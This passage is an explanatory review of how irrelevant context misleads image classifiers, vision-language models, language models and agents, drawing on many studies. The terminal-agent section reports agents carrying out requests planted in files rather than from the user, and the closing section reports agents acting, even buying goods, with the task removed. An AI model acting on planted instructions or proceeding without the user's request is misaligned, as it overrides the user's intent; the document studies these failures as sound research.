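| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds | 71.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

Using only the object box lowered accuracy on Hard ImageNet by 4.9 points. The combined method recovered the full loss and kept most of the gains elsewhere. With SigLIP2, a CLIP-type model, the object box alone lowered accuracy on Hard ImageNet from 74.4% to 57.3%, and the combined method brought it back to 73.1%. The detector was the main limit there. When the researchers gave it the correct label to look for, the combined method did better than using the whole picture.

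Cropping to the centre (second column), a standard step in testing ImageNet classifiers, brought almost the same improvement as finding the object on ObjectNet, and most of the improvement on CounterAnimal. Much of the benefit on these unusual backgrounds may come from making the object larger. Finding the object made a big difference only on ImageNet-A. Some of the improvement on ordinary pictures may also come from combining two predictions, which often helps regardless of what they are based on.

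Combining the two classifiers relies on the whole-picture one being less confident when the background misleads it, but a strong shortcut can make it confidently wrong. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures scored 37.9% and one trained on object boxes scored 94.3%. Combining them gave 83.0%, because the first network's wrong answers sometimes overrode the second's correct ones.

An earlier method separates object and context inside one network. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues described it in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), using COCO photographs, in which skis appear with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times. To find such pairs, they first divided a classifier's average confidence in an object when a second object was present by its average confidence when the second object was absent, then kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

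They then split the features that enter the last layer into two random halves, x_o and x_s. The scores for the labels are

W_oᵀx_o + W_sᵀx_s,

where W_o and W_s are the corresponding weights. For most pictures, training uses both halves. When skis appear without a person, however, it replaces x_s with its recent average and leaves W_s unchanged, so the network can learn about skis only through x_o. These rare pictures also get a higher weight in the loss. When the model is in use, both halves always contribute, so it can still benefit from the person.

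The score in the next table is mean average precision, which is higher when the model ranks pictures containing an object above those without it. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because pictures of an object without its usual companion are rarer, and this alone tends to lower the score.

| Training method | Without the usual companion | With the usual companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
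| Rare pictures weighted ten times as heavily | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| No pictures of the pair together | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Extra weight alone gave the highest score on pictures without the companion object, but it lowered the score on pictures with the companion by more than 5 points. Feature splitting gained almost as much on the first group and lost 0.2 points on the second. These figures are averages, and the gain varied widely between objects. For skis, it was 24.2 points. Like the method of Janouskova and colleagues, feature splitting keeps context available, but it requires retraining, labels for the companion objects and at least a few pictures that show the object without them. Separate boxes require none of these if a suitable detector exists, but running the detector and classifying several boxes makes every prediction slower.

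### Correcting a finished vision-language model

Retraining a large vision-language model from scratch is expensive, so developers may prefer to weaken its spurious associations afterwards. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents one such method, PURGE. It trains a model further on two sets of questions about whether an object is in a picture: a retain set, whose answers should stay the same, and a forget set, whose answers should become less likely. The vision encoder stays fixed, while training changes a small number of weights added to the language model and, in most of the models tested, the projector that connects the two.

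The researchers built the two sets in three ways:

- **PURGE-D** retains pictures that show only the object and forgets the answer "yes" for pictures that show only its background. It also uses pictures without the object for which the correct answer is "no".
- **PURGE-H** retains the questions that the model already answered correctly and forgets its wrong answers.
- **PURGE-M** retains pictures of the object without its usual surroundings and forgets the answer "yes" for pictures of the surroundings without the object.

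Simply pushing down the probability of the unwanted answers can damage the rest of the model, because nothing tells training when to stop. The version that usually worked best instead minimises

−E_retain[log P(y)] + (2λ/β) E_forget[log(1 + (P(y)/P₀(y))^β)],

where E is an average over a set, P is the current model's probability for the answer y, P₀ is the original model's, and λ and β are settings. The second term pushes hard while the model still gives the unwanted answer about as much probability as before, then eases off. With β = 1, the push has weakened by about 80% once the probability reaches a tenth of its original value.

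The original model reported the absent object in 61.2% of pictures showing only the background. The rate fell to 12.3% with PURGE-D, 18.1% with PURGE-H and 21.4% with PURGE-M. PURGE-D had trained on pictures made in the same way as those in this test, but it also did best on the test sets built for the other two versions, so this similarity doesn't fully explain its lead.

Because a model could achieve such results by answering "no" more often to everything, the researchers checked for new errors by comparing LLaVA-1.6 before and after PURGE-M on three existing benchmarks. On 4,000 questions from POPE, 940 wrong answers became right and 12 right answers became wrong. On 4,000 questions from AMBER, the numbers were 1,342 and 14. On the 2,400 questions of MM-SpuBench, a test of misleading features, they were 464 and 18.

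These numbers are reassuring about ordinary questions, but the benchmarks don't separate out pictures in which context helps. The new errors mainly involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, for which the scene is most useful. A better test would include questions about many such objects in their usual places. The researchers also ran this comparison only for PURGE-M, the version that reduced false reports the least.

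Some of the improvement may come from practice with yes-or-no questions rather than from less dependence on the background, as may also be true of the fine-tuning on ORIC questions. Qwen3-VL-8B started at about 79% on POPE in the PURGE tests, but the same model scored about 88 in the ORIC comparison without any such training. The size of the gain on MM-SpuBench is also uncertain, because the paper gives LLaVA's accuracy after PURGE-M as 78.3% in the check for new errors and 71.9% in its main results.

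### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments involve one known shortcut, but real pictures contain many. In 2023, researchers reported that making a network rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. They called this the Whac-A-Mole effect and showed it on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the usual tests check only for known shortcuts, so they can miss this substitution.

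Alavi shows that a network can get worse on some pictures even if its reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. In the cow and camel classifier, a cow's typical shape contributes +2.20 to the logit and sand contributes −2.94. If a fence also appears behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels, its presence contributes +1.39 towards "cow" and its absence contributes −1.39.

For a cow on sand in front of a fence, the cow contributes 2.20, the sand −2.94 and the fence 1.39. The total is 0.64, so the classifier correctly answers "cow". If a developer edits the training pictures so that fences no longer predict the species, the fence's contribution drops to zero and the total becomes −0.75. The classifier then answers "camel" because the fence no longer offsets the sand. A test that varied only the ground would show the model getting worse.

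In the worst case, a cow on sand without a fence, the total still rises from −2.13 to −0.75, but the answer remains wrong. If the developer randomises the ground instead, the total for a cow of typical shape is at least 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the classifier is right with or without a fence. In Alavi's model, the developer therefore only needs to remove the strongest shortcuts until the object's own features outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined.

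The calculation assumes that the classifier is linear, that features are independent within each class, and that every training picture has been edited. When Alavi edited half of the pictures in simulations, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks trained on artificial and real images did show the predicted pattern.

Automatic editing brings another risk, since an editor may change the animal along with the ground and keep the old label. A second program usually checks the edits, but it also makes mistakes. If p is the share of animals with the typical shape and R is the sum of the contributions from the remaining shortcuts, Alavi's classifier tolerates a share of bad edits up to

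(p − σ(R))/(2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)).

With p = 0.9 and only the fence left, R is 1.39 and the limit is 12.5%. If the developer has also randomised the fence, the limit rises to 50%. But if the remaining shortcuts and the object's own features always match the label in the original data, a single bad edit can make a classifier ignore the object when it is trained until it fits every picture. This is another reason to stop training early or penalise large weights.

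Group labels are also harder to use when a dataset contains several shortcuts. Waterbirds has four groups, and each additional two-valued shortcut would double that number. If a second shortcut also matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the background, both shortcuts would point to the wrong label for only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land, and Group DRO would have to learn from a group that small.

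### Choosing between the costs

Background labels sometimes already exist. A hospital knows where it took an X-ray and on which machine, so group DRO needs no extra annotation. Background replacement would be a poor choice for these images, because a scanner's noise also covers the part of the body that the model has to judge. For wildlife photographs, outlines of the animals are more useful than background labels, since there may be no picture of a given species in a new habitat and AutoBackSwap can make one.

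Reducing dependence on the background can still lower accuracy when the background is informative. On Waterbirds, with test results weighted to match the group proportions in training, group DRO averaged 93.5% and ordinary training 97.0%. In a separate comparison, Just Train Twice scored 93.3% and ordinary training 97.3%. Roder and Schweighofer didn't weight their test results this way, but AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 93.0%, so its weighted average must be at least that high.

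These losses are modest partly because most of the birds are easy to see. Losses can be greater when the object gives less information, as with fungi, many of which grow only in certain surroundings. On FungiTastic, a fungus photo dataset, Janouskova and colleagues found that removing the surroundings lowered a trained network's accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%. The accuracy of BioCLIP, a CLIP-type model for biology, fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. Combining the object with the whole picture raised the trained network's accuracy to 48.2%, slightly above its original score.

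## Irrelevant content that distracts language models and agents

When a user asks a language model a question about a long document, the question is the object, and the context is every part of the document that isn't needed for the answer. A language agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools or operating software and reading the results. The agent's object is the decision about what to do next, and its context includes files, web pages, error messages and anything else on the screen.

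Irrelevant text often makes these systems perform worse, but that doesn't establish that they fail in the same way as a classifier that misses a cow on a beach. A long input might simply be harder to process. The failure is the same only if it meets four criteria:

- **Irrelevance.** The researchers built the test so that the content has no bearing on the right answer.
- **Isolated change.** Changing only that content changes the output, as in a counterfactual test.
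- **Origin in training.** The change traces to a correlation in the training data, like the one between cows and grass.
- **Competence.** The model can do the task when the content is absent.

The effect's origin in training is the hardest part to establish. Researchers can count how many waterbirds in an image dataset appear on water, but a language model learns from so much text that it often isn't clear which correlation to look for.

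### An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They used templates to make many versions of each problem, each with one added sentence, and checked that the addition didn't change the correct answer. One problem asks how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The correct answer is $48, but the model answered $96 when the added sentence mentioned that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months.

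This test, GSM-IC, meets every criterion except the origin in training, which the researchers didn't examine. When reasoning step by step, the OpenAI model they mainly used solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. When it tried each altered problem 20 times, at least one attempt was right for 99.7% of them, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88.1%.

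Only 6% of the original problems were solved no matter which sentence was added, but this overstates the weakness. Each problem had about 40 versions in the test, so even a model that solved each version 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve all 40 for only about 13% of the problems.

Added sentences lowered accuracy more when they resembled the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it wasn't. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, such as Maria's neighbour, and 76.6% when it didn't. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

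GSM-IC has no control for the effect of adding any sentence. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds such controls to GSM-NoOp, a 2024 type of test in which the extra clause seems to call for a calculation but doesn't affect the answer. One control uses the same number in a clause unrelated to the calculation, and another uses a clause with no number. These controls serve the same purpose as the matching backgrounds in ImageNet-9, which measure the damage done by pasting alone.

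The clause without a number made no detectable difference. The harmless clause with a number lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and 5.2 when they reasoned first. The misleading clause lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. The presence of a number therefore accounts for about two thirds of that last drop when models answered directly and half when they reasoned first, and the meaning of the clause accounts for the rest.

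Later models could still make such errors. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses school problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Tests that report only average accuracy can make newer models look almost immune to irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four standard tests. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points across the four tests.

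To measure the effect on each question, the researchers then sampled 20 answers without the invented words and 20 with them, two for each of ten different sets of words. If sᵢ is the model's accuracy on question i without the words and s′ᵢ is its accuracy with them, the change is Δᵢ = s′ᵢ − sᵢ. The average of Δᵢ is the usual measure of the change in accuracy. The average of |Δᵢ|, which they call instability, also counts changes that cancel out in the average of Δᵢ. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 40 points.

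The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, in percent and percentage points. The last column is the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Random variation alone would make both instability and this loss greater than zero, so the researchers estimated its contribution and subtracted it.

| | Accuracy without added words | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
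|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step instead, its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

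The invented words are clearly irrelevant, and the changes are too large to be sampling noise. The models could also answer the worst-affected questions at least some of the time, since a model can't lose 26 points on a question it never gets right. But a learned correlation like the one between cows and grass is an unlikely cause, because the words don't exist and no training text could have linked them to an answer. The effects on individual questions were also almost unrelated across models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. If the cause were a pattern common in written text, different models should have learned it and failed on some of the same questions. The added words seem to disturb answers that were already fragile in a particular model, rather than suggest a wrong answer.

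Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad-level maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 14% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.3%.

In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers found only brief remarks dismissing the extra text as irrelevant. The reasoning was still shorter, mostly after the model had reached a first answer, when it would normally check its work. To isolate the effect, they took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write that part again. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when no text was added before the problem and in 46% when 16,000 tokens were added. The word "wait", which often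 introduces a check, became about half as common.

### How irrelevant words affect the answer inside a model

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced part of the effect to a few components of the network. They gave models sentences to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without unrelated text in front.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cut the odds of "Berlin" relative to any token whose score stayed the same to about a third. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

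Text about something else can also help. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score of "Berlin" by 1.8, probably because it shows what kind of answer to give. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives a similar example. A small Llama model tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, its leading answers included "Spanish". Test designers can't assume that text is irrelevant just because it doesn't contain the answer.

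Language models are transformers, so they use attention much as vision transformers do, but between words instead of patches. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with different weights. When the model predicts the next word, each head adds information from the prompt to the vector at the prompt's last position. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's contribution into P, from the irrelevant text, and U, from everything else.

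They then looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the right answer less when that text was present. For each example, they multiplied a head's attention to the irrelevant text by its drop in support for the right answer, counting the drop as zero if support rose. They averaged each head's products across the examples and called the heads with the highest averages intrusion heads.

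In these heads, P increases the scores of words from the irrelevant text and related words, but it has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The score of "Berlin" falls mainly because U supports it less, as some of the heads' attention has moved from the question to the irrelevant text. The model still has the information it gathered about Germany, but that information contributes less to the answer. This resembles the found-but-lost pictures, in which many patches identified the object but the network's summary did not.

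To fix this, the researchers stop the intrusion heads from attending to the context, so the attention these heads would have given it goes to the rest of the prompt. If a head had given a share *a* of its attention to the context, its contribution changes from P + U to U/(1 − *a*), where P comes from the context and U from the rest of the prompt. With *a* = 0.25, this removes P and makes U a third larger.

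Blocking about ten attention heads, or 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks, including GSM-IC. The researchers had used simple factual sentences to choose the heads, so the same heads seem to matter in quite different tasks. Blocking 20 heads recovered only about 31%, probably because some of the additional heads also carry useful information from the context.

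In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the vector at the prompt's last position with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the loss. However, it is weaker evidence about where the damage occurs, because the replacement vector may already contain much of the answer.

The four models in these tests have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The remedy also requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, so it doesn't help a model judge what is relevant. The evidence is good on irrelevance, isolated change and competence. The researchers didn't study how training produced the intrusion heads.

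### Unrelated requests in a terminal

Users leave out details that an agent has to look up, so the agent can't treat everything it finds as irrelevant. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell useful content from useless content. They adapted 89 command-line tasks by moving necessary details from the user's request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a program. They also put a distractor next to these details, which was a harmless request unrelated to the task.

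In one task, the user asks the agent to recover missing data from a database. The hint is that a log file is damaged and should contain 11 records. The distractor is a request to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all used the hint, but only the Claude agent refused the distractor, on the grounds that it hadn't come from the user.

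The table shows results for five of the ten models, in percent. "Hint used" is how often the agent completed a task after seeing the hint, counting only tasks it could solve with the full original request. "Distractor resisted" is how often it saw the distractor and didn't act on it. The combined score is the product of the two.

| | Original tasks solved | Hint used | Distractor resisted | Combined score |
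|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

Being good at the tasks didn't make an agent good at ignoring distractors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about equally many of the original tasks, but Claude resisted distractors more than three times as often.

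Mavali and colleagues also varied how closely the distractor resembled the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that fitted its general subject and 50% of those that fitted the specific tools in use. Qwen3.6-35B showed the same trend. These two agents acted on the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points less often when it appeared without the hint, so being next to useful information made the distractor more convincing.

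The distractors were irrelevant to the user's goal in all three versions. Four reviewers checked each task, and the researchers revised 60 of the 89 after their comments. But given the information the agent has, a request that mentions the right tool is more likely to be part of the job, just as sand makes a camel more likely. The test gives the agent more reason to treat such requests as relevant, since an agent that ignored every note would not use the missing details. Part of the fall from 88% to 50% may therefore come from a sensible rule that fails here.

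The distractor clearly caused the extra file, because the agent would have no reason to create it otherwise. The agents were competent, and most of those that acted on the distractor also completed the user's task. Their mistake was to do something extra, which is more like reporting an object that isn't there than overlooking a real one.

A model is distracted when content that doesn't ask for anything changes its behaviour. Obeying a planted instruction means carrying out a request that someone other than the user put into the content. By these definitions, the terminal test is closer to a test of planted instructions, even though its requests are harmless.

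The researchers tried six defences designed against planted instructions. One, which rewrites what the agent reads, cut the share of distractors that GPT-5.4 mini acted on from 65% to 3%, but the model's task completion fell from 36% to 1% because the defence also removed the hints. Another cut the share of distractors acted on to 7% and kept task completion at 33%, but it worked less well with the other two models. As with image classifiers trained to ignore backgrounds, measuring only resistance to distractors would have made the first defence look better, even though the agent completed almost no tasks with it.

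### Position, tags and prices in an online shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an online shop where they could change one feature at a time. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as staplers and toothpaste. They shuffled the products, randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and varied prices, ratings and review counts.

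The researchers used the agents' choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal, U. The probability that an agent chooses product j is e^(Uⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(Uₖ) over all eight products. The first two rows of the table apply this formula to eight identical products, each of which an agent would choose 12.5% of the time if position didn't matter. The other rows show the new probability for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. All figures are percentages.

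| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | 27 | 37 | 20 |
| Worst position | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |

Price and rating are relevant because a sensible customer cares about both. It doesn't matter that the researchers chose them at random, since the agent couldn't have known that. The same applies to "Overall Pick", which was unrelated to quality in this experiment but may reflect sales or reviews in a real shop. An agent that favours it therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake. "Sponsored" is harder to classify because it shows that someone paid for the placement, which may be weak evidence about the product or none at all. A low-stock tag had little effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

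Position is arguably the least relevant factor, since a stapler is equally good anywhere on the page. Real shops often put popular products first, so position could still serve as evidence. To rule this out, the researchers ran a further test in which they told the agents to ignore position, and the effect remained substantial. It also remained when the agents received a plain list of products instead of a picture of the page, so it didn't come only from how they processed the image.

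Shuffling the products isolates the effect of position well, but it is harder to judge how competently the agents choose, because most of these choices have no right answer. In separate tests, the newer models almost always followed explicit requests for a budget, colour or brand. But when the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Some of the position effect may therefore appear when an agent misses a small difference and has to choose somehow.

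A correlation shared by real shopping pages could explain why all three models preferred the top row. It explains their column preferences less well, since GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. Something in how developers train each model affects these preferences, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

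### Interruptions and background noise

Distracting content can also come from outside the files or pages that an agent is working on. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. Their test, OSWorld-Noisy, adds one interruption to each of 300 tasks, such as a notification, a dialog box or another program opening as if a second person were using the computer. The interruptions never affect the files that determine success, and the agent can always recover within a few actions.

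UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for such work, solved 22.7% of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with them, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The difference is only seven tasks and could partly reflect chance, since the model's actions vary between attempts. Nearly all of the loss came from 86 tasks that the researchers had chosen because the model sometimes solved them. On the other 214, it solved about five without interruptions and four with them, which is too few to measure distraction, so the competence criterion holds only for the 86.

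Many of the interruptions also only partly meet the irrelevance criterion. They have no bearing on the user's goal, but a dialog box that covers a button changes what the agent should do next. An agent that doesn't close it may have failed to adapt rather than been distracted. A notification in a corner that the agent can safely ignore would be a better test of distraction, but the published average combines both kinds of interruption.

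Smartphone tests avoid this problem when the only distraction is background sound or video. In *OmniGUI*, Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded 709 tasks and had people judge which inputs each required. For 38% of them, a screenshot and the history of actions were enough. Removing sound and video made little difference to performance on these tasks, although the researchers also report some interference from irrelevant signals.

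Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents*, used the same collection and found a seemingly much larger effect. They removed one type of input at a time, such as the sound or the action history, and measured the probability Qwen2.5-Omni assigned to the right action. In 90.1% of steps, removing at least one input raised that probability. However, this figure counts increases of any size. If steps had four inputs and each removal were equally likely to raise or lower the probability, at least one removal would raise it in 94% of steps. The model also got only 12.6% of the actions exactly right with all the inputs, so it hardly meets the competence criterion.

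### Whether training causes the distraction

The most plausible correlation to look for is in school arithmetic. Shi and colleagues point out that test problems usually contain only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number it sees, which works until a problem includes an irrelevant number. This would fit the finding that a harmless clause lowers accuracy only when it contains a number.

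If this explanation is right, training on problems with irrelevant details should help. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with a controlled number of distractors and found that training on strong distractors improved results, both on similar problems and on problems unlike those in training. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training can correct a fault whatever its cause. Shi and colleagues raised results from 72.4% to 77.8% without any training, by telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions".

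Similar training made little difference for desktop agents. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their agent on successful attempts recorded without interruptions and another on attempts that included interruptions. When tested with interruptions, the first version solved 28.3% of the tasks and the second solved 29.0%, a difference of two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that the instability they measured with invented words grew during the training of OLMo 3, a model whose developers published versions from many stages. It grew as the model first learned from general text, and again when the developers trained it to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. Some of this growth may occur because a more accurate model has more right answers that can become wrong. That can't fully explain the results for Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points in these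 later stages while its loss on the worst tenth of questions rose from 13.7 to 21.3.

A stronger test would vary the correlation in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did when they changed how pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals. For example, researchers could train one model on problems in which every number matters and another on equally difficult problems in which many numbers don't. They could then test both models on the same new problems, with and without an irrelevant number. If only the first model used the extra number, the correlation would be the likely cause. Researchers can run a similar comparison on agents that learn through reward by controlling which cues accompany the rewarded action.

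## Agents that learn to act on irrelevant cues

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which a search usually helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code usually helps. To control which cues accompanied the rewarded action, the researchers added one fixed tag to every question of one kind in each training run, such as "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" in front of all the factual questions. The agent didn't need the tag to decide whether to search, because the question itself showed which kind it was.

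As in the ORIC training, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and training favoured the better-scoring ones. A response earned one point if its final answer was right and zero otherwise, regardless of which tools the model had used.

Yang and colleagues then gave the agent new mathematics problems, each once with the tag and once without. They measured the tag's effect on the use of a tool as

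ΔTool = P(agent uses the tool | problem with tag) − P(agent uses the tool | same problem without tag).

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the agent searched the web 0.9% of the time without the web-index tag and 40.1% of the time with it, a difference (ΔTool) of 39.2 percentage points. The table shows how often agents searched, in percent, after training with three tags. DeepMath supplied the harder problems used in training. The agent in the last row never saw a tag in training and was tested with the web-index tag.

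| Tag on the factual training questions | DeepMath, no tag | DeepMath, tag | GSM8K, no tag | GSM8K, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Instruction on answer format | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| None | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

This experiment meets all four criteria for the fault found in image classifiers. The tag is irrelevant, it is the only difference between the two versions of a problem, the last row shows that the effect comes from the training data, and the model can solve most GSM8K problems without searching.

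### Why a correct answer can hide the fault

An agent can search the web for an arithmetic problem, ignore what it finds and still give the right answer. With the web-index tag, the agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 84.4% without it. A developer who checked only the answers would see a drop of 1.4 percentage points but miss the searches, which take time and money. The training reward doesn't penalize unnecessary searches either, as long as the answer is right.

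The problem sometimes shows in the agent's answers. The instruction to put the final answer between two markers increased searches on GSM8K by only 9.5 points, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. The same instruction lowered the untrained model's accuracy by only one point.

Tags on the mathematics problems had much less effect. Yang and colleagues tested whether three tags associated with code, such as the header of a Python notebook, made the agent run Python on factual questions. The increase was at most about 5 points, and an agent trained without tags showed similar increases. The researchers think the difference depends on what the agent learned during training. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This would make sense because training strengthens searching in the presence of the tag when searching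 leads to right answers. If running Python doesn't raise the reward, the agent learns no new habit for a tag to trigger.

The code tags might also have been weaker cues, so the team swapped the tags. Search tags on the mathematics problems still didn't make the agent run more Python on factual questions. Code tags on the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. The large effects appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the tag's wording suggested that tool. A more direct test of the first condition would continue the mathematics training until the agent had learned to use Python well, then check whether the code tags began to increase its Python use.

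The tag also had to be strongly linked to factual questions to affect how often the agent searched. Using the answer-format instruction as the tag, the researchers varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual. At 80%, the tag still increased searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K, but at 70% it had no effect on either. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the threshold is uncertain.

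To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues charged the agent for unnecessary tool use. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered without each call, and the reward became

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A right answer after one unnecessary search now earned only half a point. Agents trained this way searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a tag. Their accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index tag was 92.8%. But none of these problems needs a search, so an agent that had stopped searching would also get a perfect result here. A complete test would also measure how often the agent still searches on questions it can't answer without searching.

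The study used one small model, artificial tags and 30 training steps, with one run per condition. It shows that training with rewards can cause this fault, but not how often it does so in commercial agents.

### Acting without a task

An agent also has to weigh the user's request against everything that has happened so far. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the request is missing. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (experiments) and WebShop (shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. The instructions allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting.

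OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, acted in more than 90% of its responses in all three. Models acted more often when the history made the next step obvious. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in such cases, such as when the agent had picked up an object and reached a closed container, but in only 28.9% when the agent still had to choose an object or destination.

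Some models acted even after writing that the task was missing. In one case, the history showed that the agent had just selected "grey" on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt didn't state the user's goal, assumed that grey had been a requirement, and bought the curtains. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions and mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of them. Another language model reviewed the responses and classified all 920 actions as dependent on details the agent didn't have. Other actions were less risky, such as looking around a room to gather information, so the percentages above aren't error rates.

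This is not context leakage in the sense used so far, because the surroundings are relevant. An agent produced each history while working on the real task, so the history contains evidence about what the user wanted. If the agent is holding a phone in front of a closed safe, opening the safe is probably the right next step. The test resembles showing a classifier a scene with the object removed. It measures how much a model will do from context alone, and any mistake is in acting on weak evidence when it could easily ask. A test for leakage has to include a task that the context contradicts.

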